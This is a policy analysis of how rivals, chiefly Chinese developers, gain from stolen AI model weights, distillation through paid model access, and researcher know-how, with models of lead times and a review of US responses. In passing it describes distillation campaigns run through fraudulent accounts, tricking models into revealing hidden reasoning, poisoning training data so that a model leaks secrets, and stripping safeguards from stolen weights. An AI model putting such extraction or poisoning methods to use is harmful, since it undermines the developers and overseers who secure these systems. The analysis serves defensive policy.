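With *k* at 0.6, the gap reopens by 0.4 months every month. The thief is two months behind after five months, five months behind after 12.5, and back to seven months behind after 17.5. At that distance it can keep up by following again, so the gap stops growing. Over those 17.5 months, the theft kept it an average of 3.5 months closer than it would otherwise have been, but gave it no lasting advantage.

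Copying would probably resume gradually as the gap widened, so the advantage would fade more slowly. If the thief's pace rose steadily from 0.6 times the leader's when level to match it when seven months behind, the thief would be only 4.4 months behind after 17.5 months. A thief who could steal a new model every year would never fall more than 4.8 months behind, even at a constant 0.6 times the leader's pace. However, a model built for Nvidia's or Google's chips would need adapting to Huawei's, whose software Epoch AI considers far less mature, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

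The pace depends on chips, and the AI Futures Project's model suggests roughly how. If a thousand times the talent speeds up research 25 times, speed rises with talent to the power of about 0.47. Suppose compute accounts for the rest. Then a thief with equally good researchers and a fraction *r* of the leader's research compute moves at a pace of

k = r^0.53

| Thief's research compute, as a share of the leader's | Pace (*k*) | Gap after a year | Time until the gap is back at seven months |
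|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3 | 7 months | 10 months |
| Three eighths | 0.6 | 4.8 months | 17.5 months |
| Two thirds | 0.8 | 2.4 months | 35 months |
| Four fifths | 0.9 | 1.2 months | 70 months |

Smaller Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which Anthropic outspent on compute more than tenfold in 2025, belong in the top row or above it. A stolen model would be a windfall for one of them, but the benefit would last less than a year. A national project with most of China's chips could be near the third row, so it matters a great deal that Beijing has not created one.

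Once AI does the research, a developer with three eighths of the leader's chips also has only three eighths as many researchers, so its pace drops from 0.6 of the leader's to about 0.38. Suppose the stolen model triples the leader's speed. In a year the leader makes what used to be 36 months of progress, while the thief makes 13.5 and ends the year 22.5 months behind, much further than it has ever been. Without the theft, at its old speed, it would be 31 months behind. The theft is worth 8.5 months, more than the gap it closed. With two thirds of the leader's chips, the thief would end the year 12 months behind and the theft would be worth 19 months.

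A research model is worth more to steal than an ordinary one, but a developer short of chips that steals one still does not stay level with the leader for long. The stakes of the theft and the leader's advantage both grow when measured in months of progress at the old rate.

### Does the shortage make theft matter less, or more?

The AI Futures Project takes the first view. In its scenario, China steals finished weights and algorithmic secrets but still trails by three to six months through 2028. The group wrote in 2025 that "in the end, it all comes down to compute", and called for the United States to put chip enforcement ahead of almost everything else. Its reasoning fits the numbers above well. If anything, it overestimated China's position by assuming that two thirds of Chinese compute would go into one national effort. That effort would have about 10% of the world's compute, against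 15% to 20% for the leading American project. With its chips scattered among competing companies, China would lose the gains from theft faster than it does in the scenario.

On the second view, a developer that cannot buy chips has the most to gain from stealing other developers' weights. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so making up seven months with compute alone would take two to four times as many chips. Doubling a stock of 100,000 H200s at the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers reportedly paid would cost $2.7 billion, if Beijing let the chips in and Nvidia would sell them. Theft would cost about $100 million per model, even if only one OC4 operation in ten succeeded.

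Stealing weights also has an advantage over developing more efficient methods. Epoch AI points out that efficiency gains help a lab with little compute catch up only if they help it more than they help its rivals. If every lab adopts the same method, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Stolen weights don't have this problem, because the lab that built the model already had them. Catching up even briefly may also help a lab overtake its rivals later, since it can build its own discoveries on the best existing model.

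Each view holds for different uses of stolen weights. Serving users worldwide and automating AI research both take many chips over a long time, so the shortage does make stolen weights less valuable there, and someone who worries mainly about who will lead in those fields is right to put chips first. But skipping a training run, adapting the stolen model or using it to train another model each takes a few thousand to some tens of thousands of chips, which China has, and saves compute that it lacks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar distinction for China's own models, arguing that the country has enough compute for individual priority projects but too little for many frontier developers or for wide deployment.

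The chip shortage does almost nothing to hinder hacking with stolen weights, removing a model's safeguards or looking for its weak points. Even the lowest estimate of China's chip stock is thousands of times what these uses require, so export controls offer little protection against them, and the defense has to be at the lab.

The more chips Washington allows China to have, therefore, the more a lab loses if its weights are stolen. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to a single project, that project would have about two thirds of the research compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though perhaps only a quarter of what OpenAI has after tripling its spending. In the example, going from a tenth of the leader's compute to a quarter would extend the life of a stolen model from about 10 months to 13.

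## Copying a model through its public service

A Chinese developer can use distillation to copy some of an American model's capabilities by buying the model's answers and training its own model on them. The weights never leave the lab, so the measures that protect them don't prevent this. American officials now accuse Chinese companies of depending on this method.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the training text the *teacher* and the model that learns from it the *student*. The student's developer picks a skill, such as fixing bugs in large programs, and writes thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the teacher through the ordinary paid service and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It throws out wrong or careless answers and trains the student on the rest.

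In the simplest kind of training, *supervised fine-tuning*, the student learns to imitate. Take a task *x* and the teacher's answer to it, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the task and the answer so far. The better the student predicts what the teacher wrote, the lower the loss. After enough examples, the student gives similar answers to tasks nobody ever sent to the teacher. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the calculation, so the developer doesn't need them, and the student can have a different size and architecture.

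CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to use a teacher. Developers can ask it to invent and solve new tasks, or to write out its reasoning step by step. Many American labs hide their models' reasoning for this reason, though users can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. Developers can also use the teacher to clean their own training data by finding duplicates and subtle errors.

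The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a hard problem many times, and training makes the approaches that the teacher judges successful more likely. Any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after being converted to another language. A grade can be a few words long, so a developer may gain more than the amount of text it collects suggests.

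### The accusations

Three American labs reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. The most detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of making over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers, who mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers.

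Anthropic recognized the campaigns by their pattern. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but not when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The company says it identified each developer with high confidence, partly from technical records of the requests, and traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, estimated that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. The last column of the table divides that estimate among the companies in proportion to their number of exchanges.

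| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, harmless versions of politically sensitive questions | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools | 122 to 325 billion |

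MiniMax was still collecting outputs from Anthropic's models when Anthropic discovered the copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and found ways around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not name the companies involved.

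The broadest accusation came in September from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

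The advisory gives the agencies' conclusions without the records behind them, and some of its details don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI published it for anyone to download. These problems weaken the advisory as evidence of which company copied which models. They matter less to the basic claim that Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already made from their own records.

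### The replies

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the ministry did not address any of the allegations against particular companies. The companies were not publicly known to have addressed them either.

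A Moonshot employee had been more specific in July, after Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of copying Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

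Xian's reply is strong against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, because Moonshot could hardly have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in two weeks. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, which can take much less time. The reply also does not address the agencies' claim that Moonshot had been distilling older American models since mid-2025.

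Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If the watermarks were published, outsiders could check the accusation of copying. But if they are only habits of phrasing, a Chinese model could also have picked them up from American models' text on the open internet.

### How much it helps

The agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and makes it cheaper. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that these are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not paying off. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much, because a company will pay for even a small improvement if the price is low enough.

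CNAS compares the tokens taken from Claude with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. It says that even if the total were split three ways, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning set by orders of magnitude. The figures in the table support a weaker claim. MiniMax took 19 to 51 times as many tokens as R1's set contains and Moonshot took 5 to 13 times as many, but DeepSeek took fewer. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other labs, and its use of Claude as a grader would not need many tokens.

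CNAS also counts the compute that American chips use to write the text as a saving for Chinese developers, but that saving is modest. At the rate ChinaTalk's analysts assume, 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100, all 400 billion tokens would take 500,000 chip-hours, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek reported for training V3. Developers benefit more from the quality of the answers, which a weaker model often can't match however many chips it runs on. Without a stronger model to learn from, a developer would have to pay experts to write such answers or find better training methods through its own experiments. CNAS points out that China has relatively few companies selling expert-written data and training environments, which may be why its developers rely on distillation.

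The agencies cite distillation in calling DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, although people often attach it to R1. It would look low even without distillation, because it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

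Measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' models nor their data, and CNAS puts the cost of such training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars today. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag more on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to copy, but so could a decision to spend scarce chips on skills that customers pay for. Epoch AI has found that distillation meaningfully improved some public models on particular tests, and more experiments of that kind would help.

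Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks Washington exaggerates the effect of distillation. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and considers Moonshot's work on teams of AI agents its own. He expects that stopping distillation would slow but not halt Chinese progress. His account and the agencies' are partly compatible, since DeepSeek could have invented a better training method and then used American models to supply some of the data or grades. The evidence supports calling distillation a useful supplement for all six companies and perhaps the core of the strategy for some, but the agencies have not published anything that would establish that it is the core for all six.

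### Passing the gains around

Distillation can help companies that never contact an American lab. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so once one of them has distilled a skill from Claude, others can distill that skill from the published model without fraud or resellers. American labs also distill Chinese open-weight models, according to Fedasiuk, so they recover some of the gains.

Blocking most distillers may therefore not be enough. If an American lab has a 90% chance of stopping each of the six named companies, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 53% chance of stopping all six. If its chance with each is 50%, its chance of stopping all six is less than 2%. Copying from a copy probably loses some quality, so blocking five of the six companies still has value.

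A developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct requests to the models, because the lab sees only ordinary customers.

In the earlier model of a follower country, distillation raises *f*, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American advances. The measured gap of several months already reflects whatever distillation contributes to that progress.

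### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, worries that Chinese developers could use the money they save to overtake the United States. He told CyberScoop that they can stay six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of American spending, then speed up if the American market falters.

The first part of this is plausible, though Harrigan gave no source for the percentages. Overtaking is harder, because a student model that learns by imitation learns what its teacher can already do. It might become more rounded than any single teacher by learning the best skills of several, which the agencies say Chinese companies try to do. It might go further if a teacher graded its answers, since judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But once the student is ahead, it has no better model to learn from, so its developer must rely on its own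 research and chips. The money saved by copying would help mainly if the developer could buy the chips.

Distillation also takes time. Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for *h* months before releasing it, and a developer then needs *c* months to collect answers and train on them. Even a perfect student is always at least

h + c

months behind the lab's own best model, as long as the lab keeps improving. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. If collecting and training take two months, the student is at least three and a half months behind, and real students don't capture everything. Better access or faster training can shorten *c*, but nothing a developer does through the public service can shorten *h*.

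### Does the open side door make the vault pointless?

Locking up a model's weights is still useful when Chinese companies can pay to use the model and learn from its outputs. It would be nearly a waste of effort if a student model trained on those outputs could match the original soon after release in every skill that mattered. This kind of training, called distillation, falls well short of that, and stolen weights provide several things it can't.

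| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer gets | The whole model | Its own model, improved in the skills it asked about |
| Models the lab hasn't released | Exposed | Out of reach |
| Hidden reasoning | Readable | Mostly hidden |
| Delay | None once the file is out | Collecting and training |
| Chips | Enough to run a frontier model | Enough to train the student; the lab's chips write the text |
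| Can the owner cut it off? | No | Partly, by blocking accounts |
| Safeguards | Removable | The student may never acquire them |

Distillation and theft suit different users. A Chinese company that wants a cheap product for its own chips may prefer distillation, because it can design the model itself and publish it without the risk of exposing a theft. An intelligence agency planning cyberattacks would prefer to steal the original model, because it needs the best one available and can run it in secret on a few hundred chips.

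Preventing distillation also makes stealing a model's weights more valuable. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and would be ten months behind without distillation. Stealing the best public model would close a seven-month gap today, but if the labs stopped all distillation, it would eventually close a ten-month gap. That would raise the reward for theft by nearly half, which fits Anthropic's warning that closing easier routes would make theft more attractive.

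If distillation instead brings student models to within a month of the best public models, locking up the public models' weights would protect only a one-month lead in quality, and a lab would do better to spend its security effort on models it hasn't released. Measured gaps of four months or more suggest that distillation doesn't yet bring students that close, but the weights most worth protecting are still those of models that nobody can distill.

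### When a lab keeps a model to itself

A lab can prevent distillation by not selling the model. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes Fable 5, which the public could use, but not Mythos, which is weak evidence that restricting access works. But as Lohn told the congressional commission, a rival that cannot try a model has to steal it to learn what it can do.

A simple calculation shows when withholding is worth it. Let *a* be the share of a model's value that a rival can get through distillation. Let *p* be the chance that the rival steals the weights if the lab releases the model, and *w* the chance if the lab withholds it. As a share of the model's value, the rival can expect to get

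released: a + p(1 − a)

withheld: w

If distillation captures half of a model's value and the chance of theft is 10%, the rival can expect to get 55% of the value of a released model. Withholding the model leaves the rival with less unless the chance of theft rises above 55%. If distillation captures only a fifth of the value, that threshold drops to 28%.

Withholding a model also gives a rival more to gain by stealing it. A rival that could already copy half the model would gain only the other half by theft, so withholding doubles the gain. How much the chance of theft then rises depends on the lab's security. A lab that could stop routine state operations might withhold a model safely. For a lab at SL3, the extra attention could push *w* past the break-even point, and then the rival would have the model while the lab's own customers did not.

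The calculation includes only what the rival gains. Withholding the model also reduces the lab's sales and stops people from using it to defend their own systems. Giving access only to selected users is a compromise. Lohn wants the government to encourage arrangements like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave some organizations early access to Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities. A small group of known users is easier to watch than the public, but each one is another way for access to leak, as Anthropic learned when contractors used Mythos Preview for two weeks.

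If a lab withholds a model but publishes impressive test results, it shows others that the model is worth stealing. If it publishes nothing, foreign governments have more reason to spy, and its own government and public know less about what it has built. Either way, the lab needs strong security for the model's weights before the model exists.

### Is it theft?

Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called Moonshot's alleged distillation a "heist" of American intellectual property. AI experts quoted by Shen objected that a model's output is not copyrighted. Labs also routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it.

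Fedasiuk proposes punishing the fraud rather than distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. False identities and deliberate evasion are easier to define, and they distinguish the accused companies from other customers. This seems the most workable approach, though it would not cover a developer that trained on a published model or bought other people's conversations.

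Lohn told the commission that it was not certain whether distillation violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (an anti-hacking law), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or the law on economic espionage. According to Just Security, a charge of unauthorized access may fit better than one of stealing trade secrets, because the companies used fraudulent credentials, but indicting people in China would probably achieve little.

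American labs also face a charge of hypocrisy. Media organizations and artists are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment. In CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the reporter Derek Johnson calls ownership of the data in AI systems a fraught question. The labs can answer that they did not open thousands of fake accounts, but they have a weaker answer for people who never agreed to supply the data. The dispute may affect whether the labs deserve sympathy, but it has little bearing on whether distillation shortens the American lead.

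### What Washington has done

In a memorandum of April 23, 2026, called NSTM-4, the White House described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. It promised to share information with American labs, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, according to ASIS International. Writers at Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs. The State Department then sent a cable warning other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported.

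| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify and punish foreign companies that distill American models | Passed a House committee unanimously in April 2026 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation | Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, put it forward in October |
| Entity List, a trade blacklist | Require licenses to sell the listed companies American goods | Officials approved adding DeepSeek; the White House held off |
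| Sanctions under emergency powers | Stop American firms from serving the companies, then freeze their assets | Bessent threatened sanctions in July |

The Model Theft Act was still pending in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Lohn suspects that the bill is too weak to live up to its title. 何 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, that other critics think its definition is too broad. The bill relies on breaches of a lab's terms of service, which are private contracts that the lab can change. Critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against every company it names, and to protect open-source work and safety research.

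Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's blacklist, but the administration was waiting, to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing also has limits. The department listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, and the company, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 a year and a half later. CNAS adds that the department doesn't treat a model's answers as a controlled item, so an American company might still be free to let a listed company use its models.

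Because of that gap, CNAS and Just Security both propose an emergency order barring American companies from providing AI services to the offenders, with full sanctions in reserve. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting minerals that American industry depends on, so it proposes raising the pressure in steps and stating clearly what a company must do to get it lifted.

### What the labs can do themselves

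Anthropic has built software to detect distillation and tightened its checks on the types of account that distillers abuse most. It also shares what it finds with other labs. But customers can reach Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share their prompts with the model's developer. Labs and cloud companies worry that sharing data about suspected distillers could break antitrust or privacy law. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance clarifying this.

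The three agencies also advise labs to subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the student model learns less. Anthropic seems to have experimented with something similar. According to Lohn, code that leaked from the company at the end of March included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. The possibility of altered answers may discourage some distillers, since they can't easily tell which answers to trust.

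Honest customers may get bad answers too. Suppose one customer in a thousand is distilling, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. About eleven of every twelve flagged customers would be innocent. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the lab would have to wrongly flag only about one in ten thousand honest customers.

These defenses mainly affect customers and barely change how researchers work, so the argument that security slows research hardly applies to them. But stricter identity checks and less useful answers reduce the lab's sales, and some frustrated customers can switch to a Chinese model.

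## Know-how that leaves with people

A lab can hide a model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts and keep its best models to itself, but its researchers still know how it builds them. When they change jobs, they take that knowledge with them, and a developer with enough chips can use it to train its own models.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

Stealing weights means copying terabytes off a guarded server, but someone can pass on an algorithmic insight in a 30-minute call, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Many of a lab's staff also have to know such insights, because engineers need to understand a method to build it into the code.

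The number of people who know an idea matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If *n* people know it, the chance that it stays secret all year is

0.999ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is 98% for 20 people, 82% for 200 and 14% for 2,000. The numbers are only illustrative, and colleagues don't leak independently of one another, but the numbers show why RAND's researchers made dividing up knowledge their central defense for ideas.

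Some ideas leak through the product itself. Anyone who used an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, could see that the approach was worth copying. Other ideas, such as a small trick in training, leave no trace outsiders can detect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to guard, so labs can't count on their best ideas being easy to protect.

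### What a stolen idea is worth

An idea can be worth more than a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had learned this method before researchers published it could have made every later model of its own more useful, even though the method alone would not have given it a working model.

If every eight months better methods still halve the compute needed to train an equally good model, a Chinese developer whose methods are eight months out of date needs about twice as many chips as a lab with current methods. Learning the newer methods would help its training about as much as doubling its chips.

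A former employee who remembers which experiments failed may be especially valuable to a rival short of chips, because the rival could avoid using compute to repeat them.

Ideas also lose value. Without further leaks, the developer in the example would again be eight months out of date eight months later. Other labs may discover the same method independently, so some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks. A thief without the chips or engineers to use a method gains little from it directly, though it could sell the method to someone better equipped.

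### What RAND's experts thought

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who sent in their answers. The experts judged which ways of stealing insights would be feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. The researchers combined these yes-or-no judgments into scores from one to five.

The final list has 44 attack methods, 38 of which RAND had already identified for weights. The six additions are mostly ways of learning what people know or can see:

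- getting information from former employees
- drawing secrets out of employees in friendly conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- corrupting training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A lone amateur can succeed because employees make mistakes, such as saying too much at a conference or leaving a password exposed. A state can also bribe or threaten employees, have an agent start a romantic relationship with one, or train an agent to be a strong job candidate.

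These scores are judgments and do not measure how often such attacks succeed. The panel was also much better placed to judge attacks than the burden of stopping them. Most of its members worked in security, three specialized in human intelligence, and only one was there as an AI researcher.

### Restrictions that grow with the attacker

RAND's restrictions for protecting insights range from informal need-to-know sharing at SL2 to possible on-site housing at SL5. At levels meant to stop stronger attackers, the lab also divides knowledge among smaller and more isolated groups.

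| Level | How the lab divides knowledge | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Informally, by need to know | Security training and a formal exit procedure |
| SL3 | Compartments have code names and their own confidentiality agreements | Background checks for new hires in sensitive roles, and spot checks |
| SL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone | Remote work only from approved places |
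| SL5 | Nobody moves between top compartments without a formal review | Travel bans for some roles |

Each level also includes the measures for protecting weights, so protecting insights always adds to the burden. RAND expects it to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because researchers can do most of their work without copying a weight file but not without discussing methods. If a lab splits ten research teams into five compartments of two, only five of the 45 possible pairs of teams can still share ideas freely.

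With compartments, even an agent whom a foreign service has trained for years would learn only part of the lab's methods. Whether this protection is worth the lost collaboration depends on how often progress comes from combining ideas across teams, which the experts did not try to measure.

### Changing jobs is not theft

A researcher may lawfully join a competitor, move back to China or, with the employer's permission, publish a paper. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor. Someone who passes trade secrets to a new employer can face a lawsuit or prosecution, but former employees still remember what they learned and may not realize which parts are secret.

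The career of Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, shows how much know-how can move lawfully. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote widely cited papers with leading researchers there, and returned to China to found the company in 2023 (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). Stricter rules at frontier labs would not have prevented any of this. This is separate from the American accusations that Moonshot distilled Claude.

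Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began stealing confidential files about three years later, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages, including material on the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train such models, and he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government, according to Business Today (2026).

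In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as benefiting China. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

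Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

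After the August ruling, the case is weak evidence that Beijing directs thefts from AI companies. It is stronger evidence that such thefts are easy, because a disorganized thief took thousands of pages from one of the world's most experienced technology companies. We also learn more from it about stolen documents than about secrets people remember. Prosecutors could show a jury the files Ding copied, but they would have found it much harder to prove that he had carried a secret out in his head.

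### Who stays and who goes home

American AI research depends heavily on people from China. The best public data come from surveys of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These surveys count researchers as Chinese if they earned their first degree in China. In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The labs don't publish their own figures.

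Sheehan and Zhuang, who work on China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them working for companies and 40 as professors. Ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. The ten who moved to China were influential. Two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities.

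The flow of new researchers has changed more. The last row of this table is the product of the second and fourth rows, and estimates how many of the world's top authors were Chinese researchers working in the United States.

| Share of top authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Earned their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
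| Earned their first degree in China, among those at American institutions | 27% | 38% |
| Earned their first degree in China and worked in the US | 16% | 16% |

America's share of this talent therefore held steady while the pool in China grew. In 2019, 56% of the Chinese authors worked or studied in the United States, but by 2022 only about a third did, judging from the table. That fits Sheehan and Zhuang's conclusion that the United States has kept the researchers it had but become less able to attract new ones. The survey is four years old and covers universities as well as companies, so the proportions at frontier labs could be quite different.

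Researchers returning to China may matter as much as spying. If a lab had 600 Chinese researchers and they left for China at the rate of Sheehan and Zhuang's group, about ten would go each year. *AI 2027* assumed that about 20 people with broad access at a leading lab were leaking its secrets in 2026. Lawful departures would reach that number in about two years, though people who leave know only what the lab was doing when they left.

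### The case for screening by nationality

In January 2026 Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and other senators urged a ban on Chinese citizens at the US national laboratories. According to LatestLY, they argued that no vetting can be good enough because Chinese law obliges every citizen to assist the country's intelligence services and Beijing also intimidates people abroad. The laboratories cleared about 3,200 Chinese nationals to work there in fiscal 2024. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks have also asked AI companies about employees with ties to China, according to AInauten's *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*.

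This argument is strongest on coercion. A background check can find debts, lies or a history of leaking, but it can't predict how an honest person will respond when officials threaten a parent in China. Lohn told the congressional commission that China has used rewards, such as its Thousand Talents recruitment program, and pressure to bring AI researchers back. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join.

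RAND's highest security level for insights is already close to a nationality rule, because it limits access to people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US persons, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The rule would exclude fewer than 70% because some of these researchers are now citizens, but a lab would still lose many of the people who produce its ideas.

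### The case for openness

Nationality is a poor predictor of leaking, even if the risk differs between groups. Suppose a lab has 2,000 people with broad access, including 600 from China, and 20 of the 2,000 are leakers. If the Chinese staff are five times as likely to leak as everyone else, about 14 of the leakers are Chinese. Barring all 600 would remove those 14 along with 586 honest researchers, and six leakers would remain. If the risk were the same for everyone, the ban would remove six leakers and leave 14.

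A foreign intelligence service could also respond to a ban by recruiting more Americans. RAND's examples of successful recruitment include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba out of conviction. Both were Americans with security clearances.

Excluding researchers can send know-how to China. If a fifth of the 586 honest researchers moved there, about 117 people would arrive with years of experience that no law could take back. A spy who stays at a lab would be more useful to China than any one of them, because the spy can keep reporting new methods. If methods keep improving at the historical pace, someone who left 16 months ago knows methods that need about four times as much compute as current ones. But researchers who move can also make new discoveries in China, which an American lab would then lose. A ban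 on new hires would avoid the immediate leak but still give China the future work of those who moved there.

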